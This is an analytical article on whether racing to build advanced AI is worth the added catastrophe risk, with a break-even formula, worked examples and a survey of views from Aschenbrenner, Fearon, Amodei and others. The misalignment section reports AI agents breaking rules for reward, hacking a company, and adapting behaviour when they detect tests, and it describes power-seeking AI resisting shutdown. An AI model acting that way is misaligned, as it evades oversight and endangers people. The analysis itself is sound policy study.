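# Weighing a preferred winner of the AI race against the catastrophe risk that racing adds

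## The choice between racing and holding back

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments behind them disagree about how fast to develop it. Some argue for building the most capable systems as quickly as possible, because they think the world would be better off if they had such systems first than if a rival did. Others reply that haste leaves too little time to make the systems safe, and that an unsafe one could escape its makers' control and ruin everyone, including the winner. Both arguments can be right, and a government or company that takes them seriously has to weigh the benefit of a better winner against the added risk of a catastrophe that leaves no winner. That judgment draws on game theory, international relations, moral philosophy and AI research.

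The preferred side is the state or company that the person weighing the choice wants to win, and the rival is the state or company it hopes to beat. Racing means developing AI faster than one otherwise would in order to be first, and accepting less safety work to do so. Restraint means developing AI more slowly than one could in order to do more safety work, whether alone, on condition that others do the same, or by agreement.

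### What it means to be first

The race is to build advanced AI, a loose term for systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes superintelligence as AI that would vastly exceed human performance across nearly all such tasks. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it is already here.

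Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argues for racing, thinks the order of arrival could matter much more for superintelligence than for other technologies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he concedes that coming second is usually tolerable, since a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. But AI can take over the work of improving AI. Once a system can do the job of an AI researcher, its owner can run a great many copies of it, and the copies can design a better system, which can design the next one even faster. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. A side that enters it a few months ahead may come out very far ahead.

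Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which he estimates that the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The two armies were of similar size and Iraq had had ample time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same kind of mismatch, since AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a lead of months might suffice.

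A decisive strategic advantage is a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, argue that superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to confer one. It would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because if the gains were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep pace, or step in to stop the leader. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state cannot dominate another that can still destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would defeat deterrence, with better sensors finding the quietest submarines and tiny drones sabotaging the missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods even against a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to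 wipe out any lead. If these doubters are right, the first to build superintelligence would still gain wealth and influence, but the case for racing would be much less urgent.

Whether the advantage would last also matters. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Coups and popular rebellions have threatened dictators throughout history, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, and no military equal abroad, would have little to fear from either.

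### Misalignment, and why safety costs time

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers shape a system's goals through training instead of specifying them directly. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward behaviour that looks right, which pushes the system towards whatever earns the reward. This can go wrong in at least two ways. The reward may not match what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Also, many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may behave well there for reasons nobody can see and then behave quite differently in use.

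Small cases of it already occur. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the August 2026 investigations into how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also point out that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

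The link between such incidents and catastrophe is indirect and contested. The usual argument is that power, resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system far more capable than people, and with the wrong goals, would tend to acquire power and resources and resist being shut down. It could cause harm without malice, for instance by using up resources that people need. Catastrophe here means the permanent loss of human control to misaligned AI, or an equally bad and irreversible outcome for every side. A nuclear war set off by the race might qualify. The racers hope for a safe win, in which one side reaches advanced AI first and no catastrophe follows. The likelihood of catastrophe is very uncertain. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

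The work needed to prevent catastrophe slows developers down. They have to test a system where it might fail, correct it and test it again, and they may sometimes have to wait for research that does not yet exist. Aschenbrenner himself expects that developers may need to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to give a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research (work on making AI pursue the intended goals) instead of further progress. Whether a side can delay and still finish first depends on how far behind its rival is. With a 24-month lead, it can spend six months on safety and still arrive 18 months ahead of a rival that does not slow down, but with a two-month lead, the same delay would make it arrive four months after that rival.

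Rendall and colleagues argue that, in addition to the lost time, a race would divert resources from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it much harder for the contenders to work on alignment together.

### States and companies

Most of the argument for racing concerns states, chiefly the United States and China, and the worry is about which political system would hold the power that advanced AI brings. It is less clear that both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. Xi Jinping has said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads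 In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such public remarks are weak evidence of what a government is doing in its laboratories. They also would not have persuaded Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that Beijing had not yet woken up to AGI and that Washington should plan as if it would.

Companies also race one another. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead of Google, but a year and a half later, by Aschenbrenner's account, Google was a very serious competitor. A company can reason, much as a state does, that if a less careful competitor is going to build the system anyway, it is better to build it first. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*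 (2026) that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed. Public agreement does not amount to restraint, since each firm still has a reason to let the others slow down first.

A government can make rules for all the companies racing on its territory, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. The race between states also weakens domestic rules, because opponents of regulation cite the danger of falling behind other countries. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. The accord creates no enforceable requirements, according to IANS's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence*.

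### Who argues for which course

Aschenbrenner says bluntly that "the United States must win". He has a stake in AGI. After OpenAI fired him, he founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside his essays, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make them false.

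Official support for racing came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, named after the wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. As part of this recommendation, they propose long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a national priority rating for the things those companies need. Neither measure concerns safety. Commissioner Jacob Helberg explained the reasoning to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

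When a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help to address the risks. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said that "superintelligence" was "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements", and that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it, as Hindustan Times reported in *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. He uses that word for AI in general, judging by an executive order he signed on 29 September, which replaces the one term with the other, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). However, his administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to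 China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises used to justify racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a superpower's armed forces, other states would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that escaped its makers could also overpower those forces, and if it did not escape, the few people in charge of it could override the democracy they had set out to protect. The advantage is decisive only if the system's abilities grow extremely fast, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer to cooperate. But because they take no position on how likely loss of control is, their argument establishes only that the prize and the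 danger grow together, not which is larger.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premise that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and argue that racing is in no one's self-interest. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall named three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI.

Writers on both sides accept that it matters who wins and that haste is dangerous, though they differ over how much. Aschenbrenner warns that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety" and that a narrow victory would probably be a pyrrhic one. Rendall and colleagues call his fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable. They also differ over what a lead is good for. Aschenbrenner wants a long one partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it for alignment work. Rendall and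 colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, and a lead doesn't improve safety unless someone uses it for that purpose. Trump himself shares the two sides' common ground only partly, if at all. He told reporters in Ireland that those who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen".

### What a judge of the matter has to settle

Someone who accepts both facts may still favor either racing or holding back. The first task is to put the two stakes on one scale and find the level of catastrophe risk at which the two choices are equally good. The next is to estimate how much better a safe win by the preferred side would be than a safe win by its rival, and to decide how to treat the fact that each side thinks itself the better winner. The remaining questions are how much racing raises the chance of coming first, how far rivalry and enmity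 lead contenders to cut safety, how much the answer depends on the models' assumptions, and what the available estimates suggest about the risk that haste adds.

Racing may change the side it is supposed to help, so that the eventual winner is no longer quite the one the judge preferred. How strong the case for racing is also depends on the alternative, which might be slowing down alone, slowing down if others do, or reaching an agreement.

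The last question is how much risk is acceptable, which better estimates of the risk would not settle. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find second place unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Whether this could be justified depends on how to weigh a small chance of irreversible loss against a likely gain, and on what to do when moral theories disagree.

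## Setting up the comparison and finding the break-even risk

Weighing a better winner against a chance of catastrophe requires a common scale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, uses a simple one in which a catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win by the preferred side as 1. A safe win by the rival counts as 1 − e, where e is the premium, or how much better it is for the preferred side to win. (Race modellers call it enmity and use it to predict how much safety the contenders will give up.) At e = 0 a safe win by either side is equally good, and at e = 1 a safe win by the rival is as bad as a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, explains that at e = 0.4 a rival's win is 40% as bad as a catastrophe.

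The premium can be thought of as a bet in which the judge chooses between a certain safe win by the rival and a gamble that ends in either catastrophe or a safe win by the preferred side. The premium is the probability of catastrophe at which the judge finds the two options equally attractive. Someone with a premium of 0.5 would be as happy to toss a coin between a safe win by the preferred side and the permanent loss of human control as to let the rival win safely. That is a strong preference, and anyone who would rather let the rival win than toss the coin has a premium below 0.5.

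The premium depends on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as on hostility to the rival, so hostility alone does not make it large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest, puts a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of losing control, which can be greater than 1. When these values are rescaled so that a catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1, the premium is W/(1 + C). Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), the premium is 0.5 when catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory (C = 1), and only 0.1 when it is nine times as far below (C = 9).

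### The value of a policy

Assume for now that one side or the other will build advanced AI, and that the catastrophe risk, r, is the same whoever gets there first. Let p be the preferred side's win chance. There are three possible outcomes:

- a catastrophe, with probability r and value 0
- a safe win by the preferred side, with probability (1 − r)p and value 1
- a safe win by the rival, with probability (1 − r)(1 − p) and value 1 − e

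Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value of a policy:

value = (1 − r)p + (1 − r)(1 − p)(1 − e) = (1 − r)(1 − e(1 − p))

The factor 1 − r is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The factor 1 − e(1 − p) is how good the outcome will be on average if there is no catastrophe. It is less than 1 by the premium, e, times the rival's chance of winning, 1 − p. Bova and colleagues give the same expression for contenders with equal chances, where p is 1 divided by the number of contenders.

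Racing raises p, which is good, and also r, which is bad. Let r₀ and p₀ be the catastrophe risk and the win chance under restraint, and p₁ the win chance under racing. The break-even risk is the catastrophe risk under racing at which the two policies are worth the same:

(1 − break-even risk)(1 − e(1 − p₁)) = (1 − r₀)(1 − e(1 − p₀))

Solving for it gives:

break-even risk = 1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − e(1 − p₀)) / (1 − e(1 − p₁))

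If the true risk under racing is lower than this, racing has the higher expected value. If it is higher, restraint does.

In this example, the premium is 0.5. Under restraint, the preferred side has a 60% chance of winning, and the catastrophe risk is 10%. Racing would raise the chance of winning to 75%. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented, not estimated.

Without a catastrophe, the average outcome is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 under restraint and 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 under racing. Restraint has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 overall. Racing is worth the same if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.72/0.875, or 82.3%. The break-even risk is therefore 17.7%, and racing is the worse choice if it adds more than 7.7 percentage points to the 10% risk under restraint.

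Fifteen points of extra win chance therefore justify fewer than eight points of extra catastrophe risk, because a point of win chance only raises an outcome's value from 0.5 to 1, while a point of catastrophe risk cuts an average value of 0.875 to zero.

### Which assumptions matter most

The risk that racing may add is the break-even risk minus r₀, which simplifies to:

added risk = (1 − r₀) × e(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − e(1 − p₁))

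The table changes the example in one respect at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even risk | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.7% | 7.7 points |
| Premium of 0.1 | 11.4% | 1.4 points |
| Premium of 1 | 28% | 18 points |
| Racing raises the win chance from 60% to only 65% | 12.7% | 2.7 points |
| Racing raises the win chance from 10% to 25% | 20.8% | 10.8 points |
| Racing raises the win chance from 0% to 75% | 48.6% | 38.6 points |
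| Catastrophe risk of 50% under restraint | 54.3% | 4.3 points |

The premium is multiplied by the gain in win chance, so if either is close to zero, racing can justify almost no extra risk. Anyone arguing for racing therefore has to show both that it matters who wins and that racing would make the rival much less likely to win.

A side that is far behind can justify more added risk than one that is ahead, even if racing improves their chances equally. It has less to lose from a catastrophe, since its rival would probably win under restraint.

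Raising the catastrophe risk under restraint from 10% to 50% lowers the acceptable added risk only from 7.7 percentage points to 4.3. So two people who disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI is may roughly agree on how much extra danger would be worth accepting. If they disagree about racing, it's probably because they differ over how much danger it adds.

The largest added risk in the table, 38.6 points, comes from assuming that the preferred side cannot win unless it races. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this assumption in its main comparison. The author values extinction at 0 and success by an international consortium at 1. On average, a safe American win after a race is worth 0.95 and a safe Chinese one 0.8. If the United States stays out, China wins, and a safe Chinese win is then worth 0.85. The risk of catastrophe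 is 10% if the United States wins a race, 20% if China wins one, and 15% if China builds the technology without a race.

The premium in the post is small, since 0.8 is only about 16% less than 0.95, but racing still comes out ahead. On these averages, staying out is worth 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and racing is worth more than that if the United States has at least a 39% chance of winning. The author also points out that the comparison assumes the United States does nothing while China develops the technology. If the United States slowed down and still had a good chance of coming first, the case for racing would be weaker.

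### A less careful rival

The post also departs from the formula by letting the risk depend on who wins. There are reasons to do this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's level of safety affects the chance of disaster, so it matters whether the more careful side comes first. If the preferred side's risk is r and the rival's is q, the value of a policy becomes:

value = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − e)

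If the rival's risk in the running example stays at 10% whatever the preferred side does, the preferred side's own break-even risk is 19%. That is slightly higher than 17.7% because haste now adds danger only if the preferred side wins. If the rival's risk is 30% under both policies, the break-even risk rises to 21%.

So tripling the rival's risk lets the preferred side run only two more points of risk. The effect is small because the rival's safe win was worth only 0.5 and racing lowers the rival's chance of winning by just 15 points. Even if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe, the break-even risk would be only 28%, the same as with a premium of 1, because the rival's victory is worth nothing in both cases.

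If the rival is careless, there is another argument for racing that does not depend on the premium. With the rival's risk at 30%, the overall risk of catastrophe under restraint is 18%, because the rival has a 40% chance of winning. Racing would lower the overall risk as long as the preferred side's own risk stayed below 14%, so even someone who did not care who won would want the preferred side to race. If the preferred side's risk is between 14% and 21%, racing makes catastrophe more likely, and the case for it depends on the premium.

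Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds something similar in a more detailed model where the country that is behind keeps racing and gets half as much out of its safety research. Some rules that slow the leader lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because they give the follower time to catch up when both have very capable systems. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the model shows only that restraint by one side could backfire in this way.

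It is hard to say whether the rival would be less careful. If the rival is China, one reason to think so is that most work on misalignment has historically come from the West, although some is now emerging from China (*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*). According to the LessWrong post, the alignment problem also gets less attention in China, but the Chinese government, once convinced of the danger, could act on it more coherently than the American one. These are impressions of what each country does now, which may change as the systems become more dangerous.

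Racing may also make the rival less careful, as the post assumes when it puts China's risk at 20% in a race and 15% without one. A rival's carelessness supports racing only to the extent that the rival would have been careless without a race. If racing raised the rival's risk from 10% to 30% in the running example, the preferred side's break-even risk would fall from 19% to 15.7%.

Roussel and colleagues consider a pause that eliminates the risk. If both sides would be perfectly safe under restraint, the preferred side's break-even risk is e(1 − p₀/p₁), which matches the threshold they derive for a state whose rival is pausing. In the running example, it is 10%. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk, at which a state with these win chances would gain from racing only if its premium were above 0.75.

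### When the rival's victory is worse than catastrophe

A premium above 1 means the judge would rather have a catastrophe than a safe win by the rival. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate each other that much, but leave the possibility out of their model. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, however, argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

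With a premium of 2, a safe win by the rival is worth −1. In the running example, restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.4), or 0.18, and racing without a catastrophe is worth 0.5. The break-even risk is 64%, so racing is the better choice as long as it adds less than 54 points of risk. At a premium of 2.5, restraint is worth nothing and the break-even risk reaches 100%. At any higher premium, the judge would prefer certain ruin for everyone to a contest that the preferred side has a 60% chance of winning.

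Another odd consequence is that a judge with a premium above 1 should hope the rival is careless, because on this view a rival that wins and then loses control of its AI is better than one that wins safely. A judge who finds this absurd has a premium of 1 or less.

Loss of sovereignty alone does not justify such a premium, because a state whose people have permanently lost control to misaligned AI has lost its sovereignty too. The rival's rule would have to be worse than that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model in which defeat by a rival is as bad as catastrophe, but notes that even this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI.

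It is more plausible that some victories by the rival would be worse than catastrophe, for example if they led to a permanent and very cruel dictatorship. That does not require a premium above 1, because the premium concerns the average rival victory. In the LessWrong post, the value of a safe Chinese win after a race varies widely around 0.8 and falls below the value of extinction about one time in twenty, but the average is still far above the value of extinction.

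### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two win chances as given, but they depend on how the rival responds. If the rival speeds up too, the preferred side may gain little and still face the extra danger. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the general point that a bet which looks profitable in isolation can lose on average once others react, for instance if an American project leads China to start a similar project or obstruct the American one.

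Rivals may also respond to restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing companies and finds that when one slows down, the others do too, but by less. This helps the company that slowed first, but much less than a rule binding all of them would. Gan adds that the result depends on how the prize is structured, and that rivals will not necessarily slow down in response.

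A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that a calculation made from one side's point of view will mislead if both sides would prefer to go slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models both sides' decisions. Each country weighs the benefit of being first against the risks of accelerating, much as in the formula, but its chance of being first depends on what both countries choose. The report finds that two countries can get stuck in a race because either would lose out by leaving it on its own, even though both would be better off if they left together. One side can use the break-even formula to decide what to do given its rival's behaviour, but not to find the better outcome that both might reach.

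The comparison also assumes that the preferred side is equally good whether or not it wins by racing. The LessWrong author doubts this and ranks an American win after a race below one without a race. In the running example, if racing lowered the value of the preferred side's safe win from 1 to 0.9, the break-even risk would be exactly 10%, so any risk added by racing would make it the worse choice. That fairly small drop in value would cancel the benefit of a 15-point gain in the chance of winning.

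The formula also covers only two options, and in both somebody builds advanced AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, examines when a side would rather build it than have nobody build it. If outcomes are measured against a world in which nobody builds it, the break-even risk depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The break-even risk is 50% if they are equally large, 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect the result, because a side that can count on the other to hold off does not have to fear losing.

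A smaller premium can strengthen the case for racing if the alternative is cooperation. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees says that racing would become somewhat more tempting in some cases if states saw defeat as less bad than catastrophe. A state that leaves a cooperative arrangement to race risks defeat, and that risk is easier to accept when defeat is more bearable. In the running example, by contrast, a smaller premium weakens the case for racing, because the rival may win under either policy and racing makes that less likely.

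Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could keep a rival from gaining dominance, with much less risk than racing.

The comparison also leaves out timing. A delay postpones any benefits of advanced AI, but it also gives people more years before a possible catastrophe. The race also may not end when one side finishes. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might still build its own system, so a careful winner would not remove the danger unless it could stop a careless rival from following.

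The formula also rests on the assumption that the judge should maximise expected value. An extra percentage point of catastrophe risk is then equally bad whether it raises the total from 1% to 2% or from 17% to 18%. Someone more averse to risk would refuse to race at a risk well below the break-even level.

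## How much better the preferred winner would be

The running example assumes a premium of 0.5, but few people could say offhand what their own premium is. It is easier to estimate in parts. The main fear is that a victorious rival would dominate the world and never give up its power. The judge can therefore estimate how likely a rival that wins safely is to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it, how likely its dominance is to become permanent, and how much worse life would then be than after a safe win by the preferred side. The premium is the product of the three:

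premium = chance of domination × chance that it lasts × loss

A loss of 1 means that the rival's rule would be as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of dominating and, if it does, a 50% chance of making its dominance permanent (lock-in), so the overall chance of lock-in is 20%. If the loss is 0.5, the premium is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. At that premium, as shown earlier, racing is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 1.4 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

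A premium of 0.5 requires much stronger beliefs. If the loss is 0.5, lock-in would have to be certain, and if the chance of lock-in is 50%, the rival's rule would have to be as bad as a catastrophe. In the LessWrong comparison between racing China and staying out, a safe Chinese win is worth about 16% less than a safe American one, which implies a lock-in chance of about 32% if the loss is 0.5.

The table shows how four judges might reach very different premiums. All the numbers are invented, and the rest of the running example is unchanged.

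| Judge's view | Chance of domination | Chance that it lasts | Loss | Premium | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 points |
| The rival would probably dominate and rule terribly | 80% | 75% | 0.9 | 0.54 | 8.4 points |
| The rival would rule terribly, but nuclear deterrence would probably stop it | 4% | 75% | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.4 points |
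| The rival would probably dominate but rule fairly well | 80% | 75% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.8 points |

One low estimate is enough to make the premium small, so anyone who wants to justify racing on these grounds has to defend every step. Even then, the premium does not settle whether racing is justified. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy of keeping democracies ahead, which Amodei and RAND call the "entente", is against US security interests regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

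The product also leaves out harm short of lock-in. A leading country may be able to influence how others use AI without ruling them. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead partly because they can shape the rules and norms for AI. If a rival's win without lock-in would be worse by 0.02, the premium in the worked example rises only from 0.1 to 0.116. For the judge who trusts deterrence, it rises proportionally much more, from 0.027 to about 0.046.

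### Whether the winner could dominate

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds an industrial argument to his military one. He argues that once robots can do physical work, robot factories can build more robot factories. He thinks the leader's economy might then grow by tens of percent a year, and that the leader could build thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a country without powerful AI to mice at war with humans. He expects defences such as drones and better cybersecurity to work only for a country whose AI is about as powerful as the attacker's.

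Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. If no single step is decisive, a side at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind it. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would hold back their manufacture.

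A big lead would also be hard to keep. Other states could steal the leader's model. On an influential five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3, but it takes level 5 to keep out a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, and a desperate state might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI may also help companies defend themselves.

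The size of the lead matters especially if the rival is China. According to Amodei, China is several years behind the United States in its ability to produce advanced chips in quantity. If China won the race anyway, its lead would probably be narrow, so a Chinese victory may be less likely than an American one to lead to domination. That would not hold if a fast intelligence explosion made even a narrow lead decisive.

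Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such an explosion also raises the risk of losing control, in which case no country dominates. This risk is a reason to fear racing, but it does not lower the premium, because the premium compares only safe wins. The formula already includes loss of control in the catastrophe risk, so using it to reduce the premium as well would count it twice.

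Nuclear weapons may be the biggest obstacle to domination. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped its weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, he says, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it was allied with another major power. He compares the major conflicts of that time to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

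Advanced AI would overturn this only if it let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, or block almost any nuclear attack. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at once. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so he doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys, random choices, and control systems cut off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, as his colleague Andrew Lim suggests. Even with a perfect missile shield in place, someone could smuggle in a small bomb with a shipment of drugs.

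Amodei is less confident in deterrence. Besides the threat to submarines that Aschenbrenner describes, he suggests that AI might influence the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda alone might also be enough to take over a country, without ever creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. Fearon considers a similar possibility, in which AI quickly persuades huge majorities to support whatever its owner wants. He agrees that there would be little defence against such a power, but he thinks it fanciful that AI could be so persuasive, and expects AI propaganda to produce more scepticism and division instead.

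Fearon's argument is most convincing for the United States, which has a large nuclear arsenal, provided it adapts its forces in time. The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first country to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory from them, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Someone who cares about these countries as well as the United States should therefore use a larger premium than his argument might suggest.

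Amodei concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. But racing is also a very high-stakes gamble, so choosing between them still requires an estimate of how likely deterrence is to fail.

Fearon worries more about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or small groups spread distrust. Those dangers would exist whichever country won the race, so they add little to the benefit of the preferred country winning.

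### Whether dominance would last

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei fears that obedient machines would make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. He argues that people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be, while AI would not necessarily have any. AI could also read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI system that had interacted with someone for years could also shape their opinions. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that assess each citizen for dissent with almost perfect lie detection. Amodei had already discussed AI-backed repression in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), although The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes that essay as being about the positive possibilities of powerful AI.

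These arguments give some reason to expect that a regime with advanced AI could stay in power for a very long time, but less reason to expect that its policies would stay the same. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao's death but reversed much of his economic policy. A ruler's successors may want different things, so to make a policy permanent he would need some way to bind them, perhaps by having AI systems enforce his instructions after his death. Someone who is confident that the party would keep power should therefore be less confident that its worst policies would last.

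Where the lock-in happens also matters. Amodei warns that even if no country could overpower the others, each might use AI to repress its own people, and he compares the result to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer such repression. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a strange argument for keeping the United States ahead.

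The objection has some force, because if the United States won and China built a similar system a year later, the Chinese government could still use it for repression at home. That repression adds to the premium only to the extent that an American victory would prevent it. Amodei thinks it might, because a coalition of democracies with the most powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But if Fearon is right that nuclear-armed states can resist coercion on matters vital to them, China could resist that pressure. Anyone who relies on deterrence to protect the United States from China cannot consistently assume that an American victory would end repression in China.

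### What life would be like under the rival

Aschenbrenner bases his fears on what the Chinese Communist Party has done. He cites the detention of a million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, the threat to take Taiwan by force, and Mao's rule, which killed an estimated 40 to 80 million people. But he admits that he does not know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. Amodei worries most about China because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

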